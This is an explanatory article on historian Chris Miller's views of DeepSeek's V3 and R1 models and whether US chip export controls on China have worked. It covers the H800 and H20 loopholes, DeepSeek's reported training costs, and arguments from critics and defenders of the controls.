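# Chris Miller on DeepSeek and whether chip export controls work

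## DeepSeek's models and the US chip controls in January 2025

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that came close to the best American ones and, by the company's account, had cost little to train. Many commentators concluded that US limits on selling advanced chips to China were futile. The historian Chris Miller rejected the low-cost claim behind that conclusion but left open how scarce computing power was in China.

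Miller works at Tufts University's Fletcher School and is a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Miller's book *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry, came out a few days before the Biden administration imposed sweeping chip controls on China in October 2022, and Miller was soon in demand to explain them. In *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, an interview on the economics blog Noahpinion, Miller expected the controls to delay China's progress towards the most advanced chips. Miller thought officials would have to update the controls regularly, because Chinese buyers would keep setting up shell companies to evade them. Miller advised against major new expansions for the time being, partly because China's purchases of American chips, worth billions of dollars a year, were helping to fund American chip firms.

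### Training and inference

AI models require compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply, for both training and inference. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text through thousands of chips and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference means running the finished model to answer users, and it continues for as long as people use the model. The compute needed for inference grows with the number of users and the length of each answer.

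Reasoning models, which OpenAI pioneered in 2024 with o1, raise the cost of inference because they work through a chain of intermediate steps before answering, and each step takes computation. Kahn (2025) explained in the Fortune article *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* that earlier models became more capable when developers used more compute for training, whereas reasoning models also give better answers when they use more compute while answering.

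DeepSeek's engineers observed the effect while training R1-Zero, the experimental predecessor of their reasoning model R1. They gave the model problems with checkable answers, sampled sixteen attempts at each, and reinforced the attempts that did better than the rest of the group, without showing it how to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's responses lengthened steadily, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (fragments of words), while its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Both jumped when the engineers doubled the maximum response length. Because such a model writes long responses, it can need a great many chips once millions of people use it, even if it was cheap to train.

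### From chipmaking tools to chips

The American campaign began with chipmaking machines, as Miller recounted in a later essay, *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In 2018 the US government began encouraging the Netherlands to block sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. These tools print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes them, and each costs more than $100 million. SMIC would have received its first in 2019, but the Dutch government stopped the sale.

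SMIC partly got around the controls by using older machines to make each fine pattern in several coarser exposures. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced SMIC processor made this way. Harithas and Schumacher describe this in *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank.

In October 2022 the Biden administration extended its controls from chipmaking tools to AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the new regulation, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau justified it by citing the military and police uses of advanced computing in China: weapons design, faster battlefield decisions, and mass surveillance. Miller's essay adds a technical motive. Officials had been following the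 scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI models improve as developers train them with more compute. If the pattern held, a country without advanced chips would fall behind.

The regulation required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, which the bureau would normally refuse. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese plants make advanced chips. The two parts depended on each other, since a ban on chip sales alone would have given SMIC the Chinese market as soon as it could buy the right machines. Japan and the Netherlands, the two other countries that make advanced chipmaking tools, soon adopted similar limits.

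### The H800 and the H20

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for example, reaches that score. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for the chip's links to other chips.

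The rule included link speed because no single chip can train a large model. Developers divide the work among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results and sit idle when the links are slow. The bureau therefore treated fast links as a separate chokepoint.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gives the fullest account of what went wrong, drawing on government and industry sources. Officials knew that the two thresholds would stop sales of Nvidia's A100, then the leading AI chip, and of the forthcoming H100. They inferred that Chinese customers would be left with the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017. They also assumed that Nvidia would need the usual several years to design a chip that exceeded only one of the thresholds.

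The drafters did not know that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off a defective part and still sell the rest. It now blew fuses on working A100s to slow their links, left their processing power alone, and sold them in China as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100, used the same idea with some minor re-engineering. The drafters should have restricted chips that exceeded either the processing limit or the link limit, but they restricted only chips that exceeded both. The H800's processing power was above the limit, but its links were below 600 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

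The slower link speed did not bother buyers much. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the A800 and H800 were so close to the originals that Chinese companies had almost no reason to smuggle chips. Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the year ending that month, though that figure includes chips that few people use for AI.

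In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the rule by dropping link speed as a test, as it announced in the press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). It kept the old processing threshold and added one for performance density, which is roughly the processing score divided by the chip's area. Exceeding either threshold was now enough for a chip to be restricted. The density test addressed an obvious workaround, which was to sell several small, efficient chips in place of one large one. According to the thresholds in Export Compliance Daily, the new rule covered chips with a processing score as low as 1,600 if their performance density was high enough. The bureau also required licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, so that they could no longer buy through foreign subsidiaries.

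The 2023 rules ended legal sales of the H800. Slowing the links between chips was no longer enough to make a chip legal to sell to China, so Nvidia had to reduce its processing power. Nvidia responded with the H20, which was much weaker than the H800 at raw computation and therefore poor for training. But the rules didn't limit memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 fast memory that made it useful for inference. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The H20 nevertheless stayed on sale. Miller's essay cites reports that China legally imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024.

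On 2 December 2024 the administration extended its country-wide chip controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes. HBM consists of stacked layers of memory placed close to the processor. Harithas and Schumacher put its speed at 3.35 terabytes per second, against 25 gigabytes per second for conventional memory. The difference matters especially for inference, because a chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory as it generates an answer, and a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. HBM was also easy to control because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron held the whole market in 2023, and Huawei's best AI processor depended on memory from Samsung. Nvidia could still sell the H20 with its memory included, so the new limit mainly affected China's attempt to build its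 own processors.

The last Biden measure, the diffusion framework of January 2025, covered chip sales worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. It was partly meant to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through third countries. In the Carnegie Endowment discussion *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) connect the framework with the smuggling that emerged once the H800 was off the market.

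### V3, R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek had better hardware than one would expect of a little-known company. It belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund and runs DeepSeek. By mid-2022, before the first chip controls, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100 chips. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, owned that many. Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023 to pursue artificial general intelligence.

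In December 2024 the company released V3, a general-purpose model that it rated as comparable to two leading American models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them per token, which greatly reduces computation. The company's engineers wrote in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that they had trained it on 2,048 H800s. The main phase took less than two months, and the full training used 2.788 million chip-hours, which they priced at $5.576 million.

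Much of that document is about moving data between chips. V3 divides its work among many small sub-networks, called experts, which sit on different chips. Without special measures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. The engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that moves data for one batch while the chips compute another. They also sent each token to at most four servers and reserved part of every chip for handling traffic. The industry analyst Ben Thompson saw these choices as strong evidence that DeepSeek had used H800s, because such choices make most sense when the links between chips are slow. CSIS accepted the point but noted that DeepSeek could still have other chips elsewhere in its data centres. Some of the traffic also ran between servers, where it slows down any large cluster, so the evidence is good but not conclusive.

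R1 followed on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. DeepSeek built it on V3 and let anyone download it for free. By the company's figures, R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics competition mentioned above, and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%. An appendix in the current version of *DeepSeek-R1* says the engineers tried out their method on a smaller model with A100s, then trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours and R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours.

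Sheehan and Winter-Levy point out that DeepSeek acquired most of its training chips while Nvidia could still legally sell them to China. The gap in the 2022 rule allowed those sales, so V3 and R1 were weak evidence of how a Chinese developer would fare under the stricter rules that followed.

By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. That day Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17%, a loss of nearly $600 billion in value. Investors had priced Nvidia on the assumption that better AI would require ever more of its chips, and DeepSeek appeared to need far fewer. Some of the alarm came from confusing R1 with the much smaller models that DeepSeek derived from it. Kahn wrote that R1 was small enough to run on a laptop, but that is true only of the smaller models. The full R1 is as large as V3 and needs a server full of AI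 chips.

Critics of the controls extended the argument about Nvidia's revenues to US export policy. They argued that if a Chinese company could nearly match OpenAI with about two thousand second-best chips, then keeping the best ones out of China was not holding back Chinese AI, and might even have pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

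## What Miller said about DeepSeek in early 2025

Most of what Miller said about Chinese AI around the time of R1 comes from three long interviews, one in December 2024 and two in February 2025. Miller did not say in any of them whether the export controls were working, and first gave that judgment in a July 2025 essay.

### The ChinaTalk conversation before R1

*AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* is a transcript from ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology hosted by Jordan Schneider. It records a conversation between Schneider, Miller and Lennart Heim, who studied AI and compute at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. "Test-time compute" is another name for the compute a model uses while answering. The podcast version, *AI Geopolitics in o3's Age with Chris Miller + Lennart Heim* (2024), came out on 23 December, four weeks before R1. DeepSeek's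 earlier models were already under discussion, and Heim argued that they did not show that the controls were failing. Miller mostly asked questions and neither endorsed nor disputed this argument.

One of these was about the purpose of the controls. Miller recalled that two years earlier, people had thought of AI progress mainly in terms of training, and officials could name the dangerous applications they did not want China to train models for. But a country that lacks chips for inference has less AI for every purpose, which Miller suggested made the argument more about general productivity than about particular threats to national security. That argument fits poorly with the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 justification for the controls, which cited weapons and surveillance. Heim replied that the rationale had already changed. The 2022 discussions hardly mentioned the most advanced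 AI models, whereas the new limits on high-bandwidth memory probably affected inference more than training, though Heim did not think the official documents gave that as a reason.

Schneider then asked whether engineers would always find uses for extra compute, and Miller thought they would. Shortages of AI chips in parts of the market suggested that each additional chip was worth a lot, or at least that investors assumed it was. Miller would not forecast algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Chips had improved at a steady pace for decades, but Miller saw no reason to expect algorithms to do the same and preferred to "remain agnostic." The uncertainty matters for the controls because better algorithms let a country do more with the chips it has. Miller also did not know whether such improvements could be copied like recipes or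 depended on know-how that engineers pick up only by doing the work.

Miller's most awkward observations for supporters of the controls were about chip rental prices. Schneider asked him what Chinese engineers would do if the controls left them with a third of the computing capacity they needed, and Miller questioned whether they were that short. AI chips reportedly rented for less in China than in the United States, which is odd if chips were scarce in China. Miller said that either China was not short of chips or demand for them was lower than expected.

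China's big technology companies were also investing less than one would expect. Since ChatGPT's launch, Google and Microsoft had steadily increased their spending on AI infrastructure, while Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had not. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the exception. Miller suggested that the others might have held back because they feared a chatbot would say something sensitive about Xi Jinping, doubted that customers would pay, or remained cautious after the government's crackdown on the technology industry.

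Low investment and low rental prices together point to weak demand. The export controls could also explain the low investment, since companies cannot spend money on chips they are not allowed to buy, but a shortage should have pushed rental prices up. If weak demand was what held Chinese AI back in 2024, the controls were not yet the main constraint. The evidence is thin, however. Miller gave no figures for rental prices, and a few chips could rent cheaply even if the large, tightly linked clusters that developers need for training were scarce.

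Later in the same conversation, Miller seemed to take the shortage for granted. Heim explained that a compute-constrained developer, one with too few chips, runs fewer experiments and serves fewer users, so it earns less and can buy fewer chips for its next model. Miller said this made sense and added that "in addition to being compute-constrained," China had discouraged its technology companies from building consumer products. Miller thought the Chinese government wanted to direct scarce compute towards robotics and industry, and that this would hold back progress because developers learn so much from consumer and business applications. Miller also thought that a country short of chips cannot export computing infrastructure. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the rental prices, and Miller did not try to do so.

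In January, before Trump took office, Miller also spoke to Rene Haas, the head of the chip designer Arm, on Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 3*. Neither mentioned DeepSeek. Miller put SMIC about five years behind TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and said the gap had hardly changed in fifteen years. China was still importing lithography tools at a record rate, which did not suggest that domestic tools were quickly replacing them. Miller expected the new administration to keep the technology restrictions, with some adjustments. Because the gap was about as wide before the controls as after, it does not show that they slowed SMIC, though SMIC might have caught up without them.

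### The Lawfare interview

Miller's next interview came after Nvidia's fall, in *Chris Miller and Marshall Kosloff on the Abundance Agenda's Implications* (2025), a podcast that the national security site Lawfare released on 11 February. The hosts, Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, also interviewed Marshall Kosloff of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Kosloff was alarmed that China appeared to have built an equivalent of American AI for much less money, and said this raised doubts about whether the export controls had succeeded.

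Miller was calmer. After DeepSeek made headlines, he searched his old emails for the name and found more than a hundred conversations about the company, going back to mid-2024. People who worked on AI already knew it as one of China's leading developers. CSIS likewise wrote that few people in the West had heard of DeepSeek six months earlier, apart from "obsessive AI professionals."

Miller also rejected the idea that DeepSeek had trained its latest model with very little compute. By the best estimates he knew of, the company had tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, more than most Chinese developers. He took this as a sign that the controls had loopholes and that DeepSeek relied heavily on American chips. Loopholes are only part of the explanation, since DeepSeek's parent company bought its 10,000 A100s before there were any chip controls.

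A comparison with the H20 shows that DeepSeek did rely on the H800. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that the H800 matched the performance of the restricted H100, while the H20 had 6.7 times less computing power. The main phase of V3's training took about 55 days on H800s. With the same number of H20s, it would have taken about a year if computing power had been the only limit.

Discussing the selloff, Rozenshtein suggested that cheaper AI might increase spending on chips. Economists call this the Jevons paradox: when something becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total spending rises. Miller agreed and noted that Nvidia's shares had regained half their losses the next day. He also expected reasoning models to increase the need for chips for inference. DeepSeek's model was a reasoning model, so its success was a poor reason to expect less demand for Nvidia's chips.

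Miller came closest to judging the controls when Frazier asked Kosloff whether Washington would abandon or strengthen them. Kosloff expected Washington to keep the policy but claim less for it, and Miller agreed that officials would now concentrate on enforcing existing rules. He thought the Biden administration had "underperformed" at enforcement, partly because it lacked focus and partly because it was unwilling to press other countries to help. He was curious whether Trump would use American leverage to press them. His criticism was of how officials ran the controls, and it leaves open what better enforcement would have achieved.

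### The $5 million figure

Miller gave the fullest account of DeepSeek's costs on 16 February, in EconoFact's *On the Economics, Geopolitics and Technological Challenges of AI* (2025). EconoFact is a publication of the Fletcher School, where Miller and the interviewer, Michael Klein, both work. Miller said the media's main mistake had been to conclude that DeepSeek had trained a sophisticated model on a "shoestring budget," which was "basically not true." He said DeepSeek had defined its training costs as narrowly as possible and left out the rest of its research and development. He thought the true cost was probably 10 to 100 times higher, which would make it roughly equal to Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

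Miller granted that the model was good. He said its political censorship was probably narrow and that for 99% of uses it would give a good answer "relatively efficiently."

Miller attached the figure of about $5 million to R1, but it belongs to V3. The engineers did not add up their bills to get it. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* they counted the hours for which their chips ran and multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour:

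| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which teaches it to respond usefully | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The number of chip-hours is plausible. The engineers reported that each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on 2,048 chips, or about 180,000 chip-hours, and multiplying that by 14.8 for the 14.8 trillion tokens gives the total for pre-training.

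Directly below the table, the engineers also stated that it left out earlier research and experiments with different architectures, algorithms and data. A rental price for the final run also excludes salaries and idle chips. The table doesn't seem to cover all the models that went into V3, either. The engineers used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning during post-training, and 5,000 chip-hours is far too little to have trained that model as well, since R1-Zero alone took about 101,000.

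The figures DeepSeek later published for R1 are just as narrow. The training runs for R1-Zero and R1 used 512 chips for a combined 278 hours, which comes to about $285,000 at the same price. Adding the cost of V3 brings the total to less than $6 million. That is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the final runs for someone who already knew exactly what to do, but it omits the cost of working that out.

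### How well Miller's estimate holds up

Miller's multiplier turns $5 million into a range of $50 million to $500 million. He did not explain how he arrived at it, but DeepSeek's own hourly price allows a rough check. At that price, renting the 2,048 chips used for V3 for a year would cost about $36 million. DeepSeek's parent company also had 10,000 A100s. If those older chips cost only $1 an hour each, using them all for a year would add $88 million. The parent company may have needed some of them for trading, but DeepSeek could have reached the lower end of Miller's range just by using a good part of its chips for research.

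At $2 an hour per chip, the upper end of $500 million would pay for about 28,500 H800s running continuously for a year. That is possible if DeepSeek had tens of thousands of chips, as Miller believed, but the 2,048 it disclosed for V3 would be far too few.

The claim of rough parity with American companies is weaker because it depends on which costs one compares. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in the week of Nvidia's fall, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek had compared V3 with that model, among others. If Amodei meant $30 million, Anthropic's training run cost about five times as much as DeepSeek's. Miller's $50 million for DeepSeek looks similar to Amodei's figure only because it includes research, which Amodei appears to have left out.

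Comparisons with OpenAI's costs have caused similar confusion. Many people compared DeepSeek's figure with the $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had mentioned for GPT-4. Heim later objected that the two numbers measure different things, according to the summary in TBPN's *RAND researcher on DeepSeek's real lesson, export control failures* (2025). American companies keep most of their training costs private, so outsiders cannot easily make a better comparison.

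Amodei accepted that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older "for a good deal less cost." He argued that these savings fitted the existing trend, since developers everywhere were learning to train equally capable models for less. Miller agreed, but this is not independent confirmation, because in the Lawfare interview he had cited Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that DeepSeek had done roughly what Anthropic did for its previous model. Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was campaigning for stricter controls.

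Miller was therefore right that developing DeepSeek's models cost more than $5 million, and DeepSeek's engineers had never claimed otherwise. But V3's final training run seems to have cost considerably less than those of comparable American models, and Miller's comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI obscures this.

### DeepSeek's prices and the cut-off of foreign users

DeepSeek's prices are a separate matter from its training costs. R1 cost users 27 times less per token than OpenAI's o1, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*. Miller had told Lawfare that such cuts were not new because prices had been falling roughly tenfold every six months since late 2023, in a price war that the French company Mistral had probably started. Even at that rate, a 27-fold fall would take more than eight months, but OpenAI had released the first version of o1 only four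 months before R1. Either OpenAI was charging far more than its costs, or DeepSeek's prices were unusually low even for a price war.

On EconoFact, Miller asked whether DeepSeek was selling access at a profit, at cost, or below cost to win customers. Miller compared the last possibility to solar panels, where subsidised Chinese producers had undercut foreign companies. Miller called this the strongest version of the argument and an issue worth watching, but did not claim that DeepSeek was selling below cost. Tufts Now, the university's news site, later ran an edited version of the interview that kept these remarks but dropped Miller's objection to the $5 million figure for training costs.

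Miller mentioned, as possible evidence of underpricing, that DeepSeek had been unable to meet demand after its launch and had shut off access for users outside China. He thought this suggested DeepSeek could not sustain its prices in the long run. But a company can run out of capacity while making money on every customer, especially if its app becomes the most popular in the United States within a week, because no one can install thousands of chips that quickly.

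The cut-off may be better evidence about the supply of chips. A company with too few chips has to turn users away, as Heim had described in December. Yet if chips were as cheap to rent in China as Miller had said that month, DeepSeek could have tried to rent more. Perhaps demand rose too fast, or the available chips were unsuitable for a model as large as R1. Miller did not connect the cut-off to the rental prices. Without data on how many suitable chips were available, the cut-off does not show whether China was short of them.

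## Critics and defenders of the controls, and where Miller stood

In a July 2024 interview that CSIS quotes, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said money had never been the company's obstacle and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Defenders of the controls often repeated the remark after R1 came out. Liang was well placed to know, and he said it six months before R1 made the question contentious, but he was describing only one ambitious laboratory and not the whole Chinese market.

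Critics of the controls made three claims, sometimes all in the same article. They said the controls were futile because better software can replace better chips. They said the controls had backfired because a chip shortage led Chinese engineers to write the better software. They also said the controls harmed the United States, whose chip firms were losing sales for little gain.

### Whether efficiency can replace chips

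Two days after Nvidia's fall, John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that if DeepSeek's cost claims were accurate, advanced AI did not require enormous computing power. He added that Chinese companies could get around the controls anyway, by buying chips on the black market or remotely using computers in other countries. Georgetown University researchers Corrigan and Bresnick made a similar point in CSET's *Does China's DeepSeek Mean U.S. AI Is Sunk*, writing that Washington might restrict hardware but "cannot control the inventiveness of Chinese AI developers."

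Kumar (2025), a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, later made the claim more strongly. He wrote in Fortune that advanced chips only reduce the cost of AI, so China can succeed without them. If that is right, the controls just make AI more expensive for China, and a government that considers AI strategic will pay the extra cost.

Heim had described a harder limit in the December 2024 ChinaTalk conversation, saying that a country without the best chipmaking tools ends up with chips four to six times weaker and also struggles to get them in large numbers. A buyer can use five weak chips in place of one good one only if manufacturers can produce enough of them. Liang's remark fits Heim's account better than Kumar's, since DeepSeek had money but could not buy enough chips.

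Defenders also argued that DeepSeek was a poor test because the controls had not yet had time to work. Ashley Lin and Heim made this argument in their RAND commentary, noting that DeepSeek's A100s and H800s predated the stricter rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) dates the full effect of the chip controls to October 2023 and notes that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver. Heim expected the gap to widen as models grew. The models of late 2024 needed around 20,000 chips, which a Chinese developer could probably still find, but later ones might need millions.

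If the controls had barely begun to work, DeepSeek's success with V3 and R1 did not show that they had failed, and its difficulties were weak evidence that they had succeeded. The foundation nevertheless claimed that the controls had already damaged China's competitiveness.

Amodei gave a date by which the argument about delayed effects could be checked. He expected the most powerful systems to require millions of chips in 2026 or 2027, and thought well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many. He wrote that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade, but hardly $10 billion. That now looks optimistic. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, or around a million chips if each needs one to two kilowatts.

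Defenders of the controls also replied that DeepSeek's savings were normal. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report, cited an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold each year. Lin and Heim gave nearly the same rate, with the compute needed halving every eight months over twelve years. Amodei guessed that the rate had reached fourfold a year. At that pace, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should cost three to four times less after nine to twelve months. He thought V3 was about a factor of two behind Sonnet in effective training, so he would have expected it to cost about eight times less.

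The fourfold rate and the factor of two are Amodei's own judgments, but his conclusion also holds at a slower rate. With Lin and Heim's slower rate and the same factor of two, V3 should have cost roughly four to six times less than Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost about five times less, which is within that range.

### Ten times the compute against a threefold gain

Amodei argued that normal efficiency gains do not make the controls matter less. Such gains let a developer do more with fewer chips, but he said better models are so valuable that companies spend as much as before, or more, to train stronger ones. Lin and Heim likewise noted that a developer can use an efficiency gain either to reproduce an existing model with less compute or to build a better one with the same compute.

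To see what this means for the gap between two laboratories, suppose one has 100,000 chips and the other has 10,000, and that effective compute is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

| Stage | Larger lab | Smaller lab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the same methods | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Smaller lab finds a threefold gain | 100,000 | 30,000 | 3.3 |
| Larger lab copies the published method | 300,000 | 30,000 | 10 |

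DeepSeek published its methods, and CSIS reports that American firms were already adapting them. The last row is therefore a reasonable description of what happened after V3 and R1, though probably an oversimplified one. Some of DeepSeek's techniques compensate for slow links between chips and are less useful to a laboratory with fast links, so the gap would settle between 3.3 and 10.

The smaller laboratory also ends up with three times its original effective compute, even though its relative position has not changed. That increase matters because the controls had more than one purpose. If Washington wants American models to stay ahead, the ratio between the laboratories matters most. But stopping China from training a model for a particular military use depends on limiting the smaller laboratory's absolute capability, and efficiency gains will eventually make that model possible. Heim acknowledged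 that any given capability becomes easier to obtain over time. The futility argument is therefore stronger against controls meant to deny specific capabilities than against controls meant to preserve a lead.

The gap may also not return to ten. If the smaller laboratory keeps its method secret, the gap stays at 3.3 until the larger one finds something equivalent, which would take about a year at Epoch AI's estimated rate. Secrecy can also help the larger laboratory. Heim said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had stopped publishing many details of their models about two years earlier. If the larger laboratory in the example had its own secret threefold gain, the gap would be thirty.

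A smaller laboratory can also copy a rival's results without learning its methods. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which saves much of the compute that the rival used. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Allen considered the evidence quite strong, because DeepSeek's model often replied "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what it was. That sign is weaker than Allen suggests, since the model could also have picked up the phrase from ChatGPT transcripts on the web. He worried that AI might come to resemble a drug industry without patents, in which one company pays for the research and others cheaply copy the product. A company that copied a model this way would still need chips to serve its users.

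Finally, ten times the compute may not improve a model much. Amodei illustrated the usual pattern with invented numbers: a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points, so the tenfold gap in the example adds 20 points and the 3.3-fold gap about 10. On this pattern, a $10 billion model would solve all the tasks, and the larger laboratory could not improve its score further while the smaller one caught up. For any task that an older model already does well enough, a lead in compute helps little except for running more copies.

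Amodei did not think AI as a whole was near that point. He compared a tenfold increase to the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a doctorate. But he thought reasoning models were temporarily easy to match, because developers had only begun to spend money on the stage of training that produces them. Spending $1 million on that stage instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and many companies could afford it. He expected that to change as the cost rose to hundreds of millions of dollars.

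### Whether scarcity caused the efficiency

Villasenor said the controls had a more fundamental flaw: "Scarcity fosters innovation." Engineers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them efficiently, but DeepSeek's engineers had to. He predicted that China would eventually also make its own leading chips, and would then have both the hardware and the more efficient methods.

The law professor Angela Zhang (2025) also argued that the restrictions had backfired, and offered a reason why American companies had not made the same savings. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft profit when AI developers use more compute, and they own stakes in many of those developers. Zhang thought this gave them less incentive to make AI cheaper. Chinese developers were outside this arrangement and could not buy the best chips.

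The most careful version of this argument came from the economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *China's DeepSeek Shows Why Trump's Trade War Will Be Hard to Win*, published eleven days before R1. Cowen granted that the controls had hampered China's use of high-quality chips, with benefits for national security, but argued that they had also sped up the development of AI that did not need such chips. Cowen wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether this trade-off was a good one.

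Allen replied that all the leading developers, American and Chinese, were already trying to become more efficient. DeepSeek's parent company had been doing so before the controls existed, because a high-frequency trader can profit from acting nanoseconds sooner. American prices don't fit Zhang's explanation well either. By Amodei's account, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out fifteen months after the original GPT-4 and outperformed it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. Zhang's own article also suggests another cause, the price war that DeepSeek's V2 model set off among Chinese companies in May 2024. A price war pushes companies to cut costs even when chips are plentiful.

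Lin and Heim objected that if less compute really led to better innovation, poorly equipped startups would lead the industry. That is a fair answer to an extreme version of the claim, but Cowen had said only that scarcity sped up one kind of progress. Some defenders of the controls conceded that narrower point. The Foundation for American Innovation agreed that the controls had forced DeepSeek to look for tricks. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, said in another ChinaTalk interview that the lack of high-end chips had forced the company to be efficient, but he rejected the conclusion that export controls don't matter. The development of V3 supports the concession, since DeepSeek's engineers put so much work into getting around slow links.

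The controls probably influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on. To argue that the controls helped China overall, critics would need to show that the extra efficiency outweighed the lost compute. For example, controls that cut a laboratory's chips to a tenth help it only if they also make it more than ten times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. If V3's cost was roughly on trend, the extra gain was far less than tenfold. As the foundation remarked, nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would be better off giving up 90% of their compute.

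No one can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips. Allen noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a cluster of 200,000 H100s, and thought China might already have been ahead without the controls. That is speculation, but the argument that the controls backfired also relies on a guess about what would have happened without them.

### Lost sales and Huawei

Critics who say the controls hurt American firms point first to lost revenue. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a Washington think tank with corporate supporters, called the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease." Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion after the government restricted the H20 in 2025, as Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) reports.

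Allen answered that Nvidia had more demand than chips to sell. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, described a dinner at which he and Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive for more chips. During such a shortage, every chip that goes to China is one that a customer elsewhere, usually in the United States, cannot have. Switching to other customers still costs Nvidia money, as the H20 charge shows, because it had designed that chip for China. Over time, though, the company can use its manufacturing capacity for other products. Allen's answer is convincing as long as the shortage lasts.

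It does not address the other part of the argument, about Huawei. The August 2025 Brookings commentary predicts that a shortage of American chips will bring Huawei more customers, leading it to invest more in its own chips. Huawei's phones and other devices are common in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and buyers there might choose its AI chips too if they became nearly as good as Nvidia's. The commentary therefore recommends selling China capable chips but not the best ones.

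Lin and Heim thought Huawei was falling further behind. Its Ascend 910B was only 1.2 times as fast as the first Ascend 910, while industry leaders were tripling performance between generations. Allen was less sure. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his worries about domestic chip production had eased, and Allen thought Washington should take Ren's targets seriously. Huawei was already investing heavily, so the disagreement is about how much more progress it would make because of the loss of American sales, which none of these writers could measure.

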